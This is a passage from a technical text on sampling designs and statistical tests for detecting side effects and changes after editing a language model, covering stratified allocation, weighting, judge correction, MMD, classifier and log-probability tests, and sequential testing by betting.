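The second plan is a stratified sample. The editor divides the inputs into groups called strata, such as one for each language, draws a simple random sample from each stratum, and weights the results by the stratum's share of the population. A hand-written retain set is a purposive selection, in which researchers choose the units themselves so that the sample resembles the population. Neyman (1934) compared the two approaches in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*.

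If stratum h has a share W_h of the population, and the n_h prompts from it have an average outcome ȳ_h, the estimate for the whole population is Σ W_h ȳ_h. When the sample is a small part of each stratum, the variance of this estimate is approximately

Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

where S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within stratum h. The editor still has to divide the total of n prompts among the H strata, and there are three standard rules:

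- Proportional allocation sets n_h = n·W_h, so each stratum has the same share of the sample as of the population.
- Equal allocation sets n_h = n/H.
- Neyman allocation sets n_h = n·W_h S_h / Σ W_g S_g, where the sum runs over all strata g. It gives more prompts to strata that are large or variable, and no other allocation gives a smaller variance for the overall estimate.

The table compares several ways to allocate the sample among the fifty languages, with the common languages grouped into a single stratum. All strata are assumed to be equally variable, so Neyman allocation is the same as proportional allocation. The last column gives the variance of the estimated overall failure rate relative to its variance under proportional allocation.

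| Allocation | Prompts per rare language | Prompts in common languages | Chance of missing the damage | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional or Neyman | 2 | 9,900 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Forty per rare language | 40 | 8,000 | Almost zero | 1.23 |
| Square root of stratum size | 83 | 5,850 | Almost zero | 1.68 |
| Equal | 196 | 196 | Almost zero | 50 |

Proportional allocation misses the damage less often than simple random sampling because it guarantees two prompts in each rare language, whereas a random sample often contains one or none. Taking forty prompts from each rare language raises the variance by 23 percent because it leaves only 8,000 prompts for the 99 percent of traffic in common languages, and 0.99²/8,000 is about 1.23 times 1/10,000. The standard error rises by only 11 percent, and adding about 1,800 common-language prompts would reverse the increase. Equal allocation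 is a poor choice because it assigns only 196 prompts to almost all of the traffic.

### Why Neyman allocation can starve rare strata

Neyman allocation minimizes the error in the overall average. A 10-point error in the editor's estimate for the damaged language would change the estimated overall rate by only 0.002 points, so estimating the overall rate well requires almost no samples from that language. But someone checking for side effects also wants to know whether any single language is broken.

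Neyman allocation also depends on standard deviations that the editor doesn't know before testing. Suppose the edit breaks half the answers in one rare language and 1 percent in every other language. The standard deviation is then 0.5 in the damaged language and about 0.1 elsewhere, so the rule gives the damaged language ten prompts and each other rare language two. Ten prompts would miss the damage only about once in a thousand samples, but the editor would already have to know about the damage to choose this allocation.

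Estimating the standard deviations from a small pilot sample can make the allocation worse. With two pilot prompts in the damaged language, there is a one-in-four chance that both get good answers. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns that language no further prompts.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, acknowledge the same danger in their own method, which is designed to estimate an average. In one of their test populations, the group with the highest error rate, 35 percent, makes up 1 percent of the total, and the formula gives it only about two of the first 100 labels. They also give a version of the rule for unequal costs, in which n_h is proportional to W_h S_h/√c_h, where c_h is the cost of one label. If a grader who reads a rare language charges nine times the usual fee, that language's allocation relative to the other strata falls to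 a third of what it would be at the usual fee.

Morikawa and colleagues advise evaluators to set a minimum quota for every stratum, report how many labels each one received, and choose the measures for each subgroup in advance. To test a model edit, an evaluator would set the rare-language quotas first and use proportional or Neyman allocation only for the remaining prompts. If the evaluator tests fifty languages, a few may look damaged by chance, so the quotas also need to be large enough to detect damage at a stricter significance threshold than a single test would use.

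### Weighting unequal samples

A sample with extra prompts from rare languages gives the wrong overall rate unless the editor corrects for the imbalance. The standard correction comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. As the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* explains, their method divides each observation by its inclusion probability π_k, which is the probability that the sample contains unit k. For an average over N units, this gives

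(1/N) Σ y_k / π_k

where y_k is the outcome for unit k and the sum runs over the sample. Unit k enters the sample with probability π_k and adds y_k/π_k when it does, so on average it adds exactly y_k. The estimate is therefore unbiased.

Suppose the log in the example contains 10 million requests. Each rare language has 2,000 of them, so a quota of 40 gives each request an inclusion probability of 0.02 and a weight of 50. The common languages have 9.9 million requests and 8,000 places in the sample, so each sampled request in those languages has a weight of about 1,238. If 20 sampled answers in the damaged language are broken, they represent 1,000 broken requests, or 0.01 percent of the log. Without the weights, those 20 answers would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, 20 times their weighted contribution.

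An editor can give each request a different inclusion probability, such as a higher one for prompts that resemble the edited facts or mention medicines. The method works as long as the editor knows each probability and none is zero. Conversations that the log omits have an inclusion probability of zero, so weighting can't recover them. Sampling unequally and then reweighting also applies to a model's outputs, where it is called importance sampling.

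A rarely sampled prompt has a large weight, so a single surprising result can dominate the estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* when they tried to estimate one model's accuracy using a smaller model as a guide. They first adapted an existing method that samples individual questions according to the small model's uncertainty and reweights the results. The adapted method did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the small model was confident about a question that was hard for the larger one, the question was unlikely to be sampled but had a huge weight when it was. Stratified sampling reduces this risk because all prompts in a stratum have the same weight.

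### Long conversations and repeated outputs

These formulas all assume that prompts within a stratum are independent draws, but often they aren't. An editor who needs 40 prompts in a rare language might take ten turns from each of four conversations, but turns from one conversation share a user, a topic and a style. If the edit broke the model's answers about one conversation's topic, many of that conversation's turns would fail together.

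The design effect measures how much this kind of clustering increases the variance. If every cluster contains m observations, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster, the variance is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. The sum of m observations, each with variance σ², has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the correlation between pairs. Dividing by mσ² gives the design effect. With ten turns per conversation and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 40 turns give about as much information as seven independent prompts. Miller found that grouped questions tripled the standard error on one benchmark, which corresponds to a design effect of nine.

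The editor can avoid clustering by drawing only one turn from each conversation. But if they choose conversations with equal probability, a turn in a twenty-turn conversation is only a twentieth as likely to be sampled as the turn in a one-turn conversation. They then have to weight each sampled turn by the length of its conversation to represent the traffic correctly.

Several outputs from one prompt also form a cluster. How much the repeats help depends on how the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fixed prompt produces the failure when the editor samples the model once, varies across prompts. Here ρ is the variance of the elicitation probabilities across prompts divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average. Suppose half the answers in the damaged language are broken. If every prompt fails half the time, ρ is 0, and 40 outputs from one prompt give the editor as much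 information about the failure rate as one output from each of 40 prompts. If half the prompts always fail and the other half never do, ρ is 1, and an editor who samples one prompt 40 times has a 50 percent chance of seeing no failure.

New prompts usually tell the editor more than repeated outputs, but they can also cost more. Survey statisticians have studied this trade-off for a long time. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, notes that Mahalanobis used multi-stage sampling for crop surveys in India as early as 1937 and later worked out cost and variance functions for designing surveys efficiently. If finding a new prompt costs c₁ and producing and grading one output costs c₂, the best number of outputs per prompt is

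m = √(c₁(1 − ρ) / (c₂ρ))

If ρ is 0.5 and a new prompt costs nine times as much as an output, the editor should sample three outputs from each prompt.

The analysis also has to keep the clusters together. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested models on existing sets of rephrased benchmark questions and calculated the uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap. This method repeatedly resamples whole questions, with replacement, along with all their rephrasings, and measures how much the average varies between samples. They also point out that the same people or process usually word all the questions in a benchmark, so even separate questions may share quirks of style. Forty prompts written by one native speaker have the same weakness.

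### Two-phase designs

People who can read the rare languages and judge the answers may be the scarcest resource in this check. A two-phase design limits their workload. The editor takes an easier measurement on a large first sample, then has these readers judge only a random subsample of it.

The editor can use the quick measurement to find the strata. If the log doesn't record each prompt's language, the editor has to classify prompts before filling the quotas. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) describes several ways to do this. In one plan, the researchers classify a whole sample and then thin the strata to the ratios that Neyman allocation requires. In another, they draw units one at a time, classify each one, and discard it if its stratum's quota is already full. To find 40 prompts in a language that makes up 0.02 percent of traffic, the editor would have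 to classify about 200,000 prompts on average. Filling all fifty quotas would take about 280,000, which is feasible for language-detection software but not for people.

A quick measurement can also replace the grader on most prompts. Suppose an automatic judge, usually another language model, grades the answers to all 2,000 logged requests in the damaged language and marks 33 percent as broken. A native speaker then grades a random 40 of those answers and finds 20 broken. The judge had marked 12 of those 20 as broken and none of the others, which suggests that it misses failures in about 20 percent of all answers (8 of 40). Adding this to the judge's 33 percent gives a corrected estimate of 53 percent.

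This correction is the basis of prediction-powered inference. If ŷ_i is the judge's grade for answer i and y_i is the human's, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)

where the first sum runs over all N answers and the second over the n that a human graded. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the second term measures the judge's average error. A good judge makes it more precise, since the variance depends on the errors y_i − ŷ_i instead of the grades themselves. In the example, the standard error is about 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the 40 human grades alone. Getting the same precision from human grades alone would take about 62 of them.

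Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that this formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by an adjustable factor λ, which shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative. PPI++ corresponds to another established survey method, the generalized regression estimator. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) makes the same connection and studies the complication that arises when the predictor's training data overlap with the graded sample. An editor who tunes the judge on the native speaker's grades and then corrects it with the same grades would face this problem.

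Mozer also identifies a mistake that matters for rare languages, which is to correct the judge's estimates for all languages by the same amount. Suppose the judge understates the failure rate by 20 percentage points in the damaged language but by only 1 point in the common languages. Nearly all the human grades in a representative sample come from common languages, so a single correction calculated from them is about 1 point. The estimate for the damaged language is then still about 19 points too low, and grading more answers in the same proportions would not help. Correcting each language separately fixes this, but it requires human grades in every language, so the judge can't replace the quotas.

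The same mistake can bias a comparison between the original and edited models. If an edit makes answers shorter, the judge may grade them more harshly, and a correction pooled across the two models would leave that bias in place, so the editor has to estimate the judge's error separately for each model. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) applies the same principle to experiments by setting the number of items humans grade in each stratum separately for each treatment group.

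### Which answers a human should grade

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, studied this choice for an editor who wants to know whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. If both versions give the same final answer, the score must be 0, so no human needs to grade that prompt. For the other prompts, a judge estimates the probability of each score, and humans grade one prompt at a time until the evidence is conclusive.

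A version of Neyman allocation for single prompts has humans check mostly those on which the judge is uncertain. It rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident, but a mistake on one of these does the most damage to the estimate. Suppose the judge is 99 percent sure that only the new version is right. If a human finds that only the old version is right, the score is nearly 2 below the prediction, and the weighting multiplies this error because the prompt was so unlikely to be selected. A test that guarantees a low rate of wrong decisions has to allow for such errors even if they never happen, so it accumulates evidence slowly.

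Zhou and colleagues instead choose each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its score could fall below the judge's prediction. They tested the method on four language model updates, such as Llama-2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On average, Neyman allocation needed 9.47 times as many human grades as their method, and uniform sampling with the judge's correction needed 1.36 times as many. In one set of simulations, the number of grades Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent.

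These ratios apply to a test that can stop at any time, so they don't mean that Neyman allocation is nine times worse for estimating an average from a fixed sample. The test also concerns the average over a whole pool of prompts, so an editor would have to run it separately on each rare language. But in both settings, a check that takes few samples where the judge is confident will rarely include the prompts where the judge is confident and wrong.

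### What the experiments on language models found

Liu, Liu and colleagues got better results by replacing their individual weights with strata. A small model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five strata by how much the meanings of those answers vary. It then approximates Neyman allocation, using the consistency of the small model's answers to estimate how much the larger model's results will vary in each stratum. The table gives the results on 3,000 academic questions, averaged over budgets of 50 to 800 labels. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true score.

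| Allocation | Mean squared error relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The approximation captured most of the available gain, but even perfect knowledge reduced the error by only 17 percent. The small differences in the table are uncertain. With 100 labels, the approximation appeared to do 5 points better than the theoretical optimum, which must be due to chance or rounding. The method is also conservative. It adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, and those estimates can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be much more than 1.7 times another's, apart from the effects of rounding and minimum counts.

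TS-Neyman, by Morikawa and colleagues, estimates each stratum's standard deviation as labels arrive. After a few labels from each stratum, it draws a plausible value for each standard deviation, given the data so far, and takes the next label from the stratum where it would most reduce the variance of the estimate. A stratum with few labels has an uncertain standard deviation, so the method occasionally draws a high value and samples that stratum again. This keeps the method from undersampling a stratum just because its first few labels happened to be similar.

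Morikawa and colleagues tested this on a classifier of online comments, with strata based on the classifier's confidence. The method's mean squared error stayed within about 8 percent of the optimum. With 2,000 labels, a simpler rule that treated each early estimate as exact had 33.6 times the optimal error. It assigned 1,506 labels to the least confident fifth of the comments, when the optimum was 703. Equal allocation, which was also proportional here because the strata were equal in size, was never more than 21 percent worse than the optimum. A simple fixed allocation is therefore much safer for an editor than one based on standard deviations from a tiny pilot.

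Sampling and correction can use the same automatic scores, which makes their gains easy to confuse. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated these gains using three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. They divided the answers into ten strata by automatic score, allocated human labels in proportion to each stratum's size, and averaged the labels without correction. On the preference data, mean squared error was 7 to 62 percent higher without the strata.

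Correction added little after stratification because the strata already captured most of the information in the scores. Even the best linear correction, which Liu, Zou and colleagues chose with hindsight, reduced the error by only 1.00 to 5.27 percent. Without the strata, the same kind of correction reduced it by 5 to 38 percent on the preference data.

Changing the allocation had much larger effects. When the researchers used the scores to approximate Neyman allocation, the change in error ranged from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase across the 19 systems. In the worst case, the automatic scorer rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certain to be good, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. Humans approved of only 77 percent of those answers.

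A pilot helped in some cases but made the confidence intervals unreliable. Averaging the pilot-based quotas with the score-based quotas gave a lower error than the score-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88.09 to 93.54 percent of the time. With the original pilot quotas, coverage fell as low as 75.24 percent. One reason is that a damaged stratum that looks undamaged in the pilot receives few further labels, so the misleading pilot results keep most of their weight.

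Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a plain weighted average. That suits the common languages in the example, where the editor wants an accurate overall rate. These experiments did not test whether a design finds damage in a group that makes up 0.02 percent of traffic, so they are no reason to drop the fixed quotas for rare languages.

### Unknown or badly drawn strata

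Strata that don't match the real pattern of damage still give an unbiased overall estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove this for any division of the prompts, provided that the editor samples randomly within each stratum and knows its size. But poorly matched strata make the estimate less precise and can leave the damage undetected.

Errors in language detection are especially serious for rare languages. Suppose the software wrongly assigns 1 percent of common-language prompts to the rare languages, spread evenly among them. These mistakes amount to about 1 percent of all traffic, as much as the fifty rare languages themselves, so only about 20 of the 40 prompts in each quota are in the intended language. The chance of missing the damage is still only about one in 100,000 (0.75⁴⁰), but the measured failure rate in that stratum falls from 50 to about 25 percent. Some rare-language prompts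 are also wrongly assigned to the common stratum, where each has a small chance of selection and, if selected, a weight of 1,238 instead of 50. It is therefore worth having a person confirm the language of each prompt in the rare quotas.

Damage may also be confined to part of a stratum. If medical questions make up 5 percent of the prompts in a language and the edit breaks half of those answers, a sample of 40 prompts from that language misses the damage 36 percent of the time (0.975⁴⁰). This is almost the same chance as in the original uniform sample, because the new sample is stratified by language but not by subject. Scripts can cause the same problem. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in Hindi worked in Roman letters but barely worked in the native script.

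Dividing the strata further soon requires too many prompts. Fifty languages and twenty subjects make 1,000 combinations, which would need 40,000 prompts at forty each. Finer strata can also make the overall estimate worse when labels are scarce. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' tests, eight strata gave a higher error than five. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that with 100 labels in 40 strata, 30 strata received only two labels each, and halving the number of score bins gave a better estimate. An editor can spread each language's 40 prompts across subjects, then pool the results once by language and once by subject. This would reveal damage to a whole language or a whole subject, but it could still miss damage to one subject in one language.

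The editor can also form strata from the models' behaviour, by computing the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions for every prompt in a large first sample. This takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to read the language. Prompts with a large divergence can then form one stratum, and native speakers can grade a larger share of it. The low-divergence stratum still needs its own quota, because a change that barely alters the first few tokens may still alter the answer.

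### Translated prompts as substitutes

A service with a million requests a day receives 200 in each of the fifty languages, which is enough to fill the quotas with real prompts. A service with 10,000 a day receives only two in each, and a laboratory testing a model before its first release has none. Machine translation can produce as many prompts as the editor wants, but they come from a different population than the prompts users send.

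Prompts translated from English cover what English speakers ask about, in formal sentences that follow English structure. Real users may mix languages, write in Roman letters or ask about local laws and crops. Translation software may also make more mistakes in rare languages because it has had less text to learn from. If an edit breaks 50 percent of answers to prompts written by native speakers and 20 percent of answers to translated ones, an editor who tests only translated prompts will underestimate the breakage by 30 points, however many they translate.

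Translated prompts can still reveal damage from an edit. If the original model answers a translated prompt well and the edited model answers the same prompt with nonsense, a clumsy translation can't be the whole explanation, so the edit has done some damage in that language. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the edit did no damage, because native prompts may use words and topics that the translations lack.

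Translation's advantage is that the editor can ask the same questions in every language, so differences between languages can't come from differences in subject, apart from what the translation changes. But the versions of one question form a cluster. Forty English questions in fifty languages make 2,000 prompts. With a correlation of only 0.1 between versions of the same question, the design effect for the average over all the languages is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 2,000 prompts give about as much information about that average as 340 independent ones. The test is also limited to the subjects of the original forty questions, so if none of them is about medicine, it covers no medicine in any language.

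The editor can check how well the translations work by collecting even a small number of prompts written by native speakers and reporting the failure rates for the two sets separately. With 40 prompts in each set, the editor would usually detect a difference between failure rates of 50 and 20 percent, which is about three standard errors, but would usually miss a difference of 10 points. If native speakers are available to grade the answers, asking them to write some of the prompts too may be the easiest way to improve the test.

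## Testing whether the distribution of outputs has changed

After collecting answers from the original and edited models on a sample of inputs, an editor has to decide whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. If they know what to look for, such as broken answers in one language, they can compare the two models' failure rates. A two-sample test can also detect changes that nobody specified in advance. It tests the null hypothesis that two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

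### Separating a change in inputs from a change in outputs

Suppose a model receives input x with probability π(x) and gives output y with probability P(y|x). A log of conversations is a sample from the product π(x)P(y|x). An edit changes only P, but the product also changes when users start asking about different things. If the share of requests in Swahili doubles between March and June, the share of answers in Swahili will roughly double too. A test comparing the answers from the two months could reject the null hypothesis even if nobody had edited the model.

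Someone who edits a model can keep differences in inputs from affecting the comparison by giving the original and edited models the same prompts, as *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does. For someone who has only logs from two periods, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes tests that don't require matching prompts. One of them reweights the second log so that its mix of inputs matches the first, then checks whether a classifier can still tell the two logs apart. The analyst has to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates can look like a change in the model.

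### Why ordinary tests struggle with text

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) points out that most classical two-sample tests are efficient only for one-dimensional data, in which each observation is a single number. The t-test, for example, compares the means of two samples, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the proportion of each sample that falls below each possible value.

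A language model's answers are token sequences that vary in length and have no natural order from low to high. Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token answers. Most long answers occur only once, so a chi-squared test, which counts how often each answer occurs, gives almost no information.

The editor could reduce each answer to a number, such as its length or a toxicity score, and use a classical test, but the test would detect only changes that affect that number.

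### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions using only a rule for how similar two outputs are. The rule is a function k(y, y′), called a kernel. If y₁ and y₂ are independent outputs from the original model, and z₁ and z₂ are independent outputs from the edited model, then

MMD² = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(z₁, z₂)] − 2E[k(y₁, z₁)]

where E denotes an average over random outputs. The first two terms measure how much each model's outputs resemble one another, and the third measures how much the two models' outputs resemble each other. If the models are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. This is the same idea as subtracting each model's disagreement with itself from the disagreement between the models. For right-or-wrong verdicts, with a kernel of 1 when two verdicts match and 0 otherwise, MMD² is exactly twice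 that excess disagreement.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token. Suppose each word is one token, and two models each answer a question about pets twice. The original model outputs "get a cat" and "get a dog", and the edited model outputs "get one cat" and "buy one cat". The table shows the number of matching positions for each pair of outputs.

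| | get a dog | get one cat | buy one cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| get a cat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| get a dog | | 1 | 0 |
| get one cat | | | 2 |

The original model's two answers match in 2 positions, and so do the edited model's. The four pairs with one answer from each model match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

To judge whether 2 is large, the editor can use a permutation test. If the edit had changed nothing, it would not matter which answers carried which model's label. The editor therefore shuffles the labels, recalculates the estimate and finds how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. That proportion is the p-value, and the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is below the chosen false-positive rate. Four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways. The real split gives 2 and the others both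 give −1 (an estimate can be negative even though the true MMD² can't), so the p-value is 1/3. This is the smallest p-value possible with two answers from each model. Four from each allow 35 splits, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03. Real tests use many more answers and a random selection of splits.

#### What the kernel decides

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A one-hot kernel, which is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, can detect any difference given enough samples. But with long answers, a small sample may contain no identical pairs, so the test has little power. A kernel based on whether each answer is correct detects only changes in accuracy.

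The Hamming kernel gives partial credit when answers match at some positions, so it works with fewer samples, but it detects only changes in how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the original model outputs "red car" half the time and "blue bus" half the time, and the edited model outputs "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, yet the true MMD² is zero because each word is as common as before in its position. The kernel also gives too much weight to some harmless changes. If the edited model starts every answer with "Well," all the later tokens shift and most of the matches disappear.

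#### Results of Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues wanted customers to be able to check whether a company was serving the model it advertised. They asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. The altered models used lower numerical precision or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With ten samples per prompt, or 250 from each model, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

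The median conceals large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of tests that rejected equality.

| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Watermarked | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93 | 79 | 100 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 8 | 62 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 54 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 30 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12 | 6 | 43 | 6 |

The test almost always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but could barely distinguish the 8-bit version from the original. An editor therefore can't assume that a test that did well on another model will have good power on their own.

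In the experiment most relevant to side effects, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the data, which took 42 small updates, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on code had altered how the model continued ordinary prose. The researchers conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, are hard to confine to one kind of input.

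In the summer of 2024, they also tested 31 commercial services running Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave outputs that differed from those of the published weights.

### Classifier tests

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which model wrote each answer. If the two output distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than chance on answers it hasn't seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the procedure as follows:

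1. Label the original model's outputs 0 and the edited model's outputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Calculate how likely such a high accuracy would be from guessing.

A classifier that guesses on n held-out outputs has an average accuracy of 50 percent, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). For 1,000 outputs the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so we can reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal at the 5 percent level if accuracy is above about 52.6 percent.

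If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.82 is half the critical value for a 5 percent test. A classifier that is right 52 percent of the time gives a power of 35 percent with 1,000 held-out outputs and 81 percent with 4,000. Holding out more outputs makes a given accuracy easier to confirm, but it leaves fewer for training, so the classifier may be less accurate.

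The classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ plus half the total variation distance between the distributions, so any classifier's true accuracy gives a lower bound on that distance. The editor can also read the answers that the classifier identified most confidently, which often show how the models differ.

These classifiers work well when the difference is large. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), one distinguished the outputs of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8 percent accuracy. They do much worse when the difference is small. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples from each version. The accuracies ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent,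 no better than guessing.

Chance-level accuracy is evidence only that this classifier found no difference, because a classifier that learns a model's style may fail to detect wrong answers. Compression did change many of the verdicts of the 8-bit model that Kübler and colleagues tested.

MMD also has trouble detecting slight changes. In Cai and colleagues' MMD tests, power to detect 8-bit compression stayed below 20 percent for the smaller models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that its rank-based test had consistently higher power than MMD, including on a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, but it requires the auditor to run a reference copy of the model.

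### Tests on token probabilities

Sampling an answer discards most of the information in a model's predictions. Suppose an edit raises the probability of some token from 30 to 31 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by counting sampled tokens, the editor would need about 33,000 samples from each model. If the software reports the probability itself, the editor can see the change almost immediately, although rounding noise makes repeated requests differ slightly.

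Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this principle. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request several times, average the log-probability of each token, and do the same for the model they want to compare. The test statistic is

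S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two models' average log-probabilities for token i, and m is the number of tokens that appeared in either set of results. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

The methods were compared on 58 altered versions of each of five small models, made by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. The table shows how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones. The AUC is the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for one test an hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

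| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Hamming MMD | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. The log-probability test is also far more sensitive to some changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers removed only one weight in 1,024, while the MMD test reached that level only when they removed half the weights. The log-probability test could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

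The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints, each a specific model offered by a specific company, every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Only 23 percent of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities.

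#### Inputs that balance on an edge

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. They search for border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two leading tokens are almost exactly tied. A model's scores for two tokens, z₁ and z₂, determine the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T:

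p₁/p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂)/T)

If an edit moves two tokens' tied scores apart by 0.01, the higher-scoring token's probability rises from 50 to only 50.25 percent at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995 percent at a temperature of 0.001. On an ordinary prompt with a clear favourite, the same edit would have no visible effect at low temperature, because the model would choose the favourite every time anyway.

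To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times to record the model's normal outputs. Each later check uses five border inputs, sampled three times each. On altered versions of nine small models, this method detected the changes with an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only output text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

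They found border inputs for up to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter model.

Both methods are excellent at detecting that a model has changed, but they provide little information about side effects. An editor already knows that the edit changed the model, and a different response to the letter "x" doesn't show whether the model still answers medical questions in Swahili. The editor can learn more by computing log-probabilities on prompts drawn from the target population, but this still covers only the tokens examined.

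### Testing by betting

The tests so far assume that the editor chooses the number of samples in advance. Testing after each batch and stopping at the first detected change produces too many false alarms. An editor who tests all the samples collected so far at the 5 percent level after each of 20 equal batches will wrongly conclude that an unchanged model's outputs have changed about a quarter of the time.

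Testing by betting lets the editor stop the test at any point. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) set out a general framework for such two-sample tests, and *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models behave differently. If the models behave identically, the bets are fair and no strategy can be expected to make money, so a large fortune is evidence of a difference.

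For each prompt, a grader gives the original model's answer a score b and the edited model's answer a score b′, both between 0 and 1. Before seeing the scores, the bettor chooses a function φ, based only on earlier results, that tries to tell the models apart. The wealth then changes according to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance. A result called Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the editor can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

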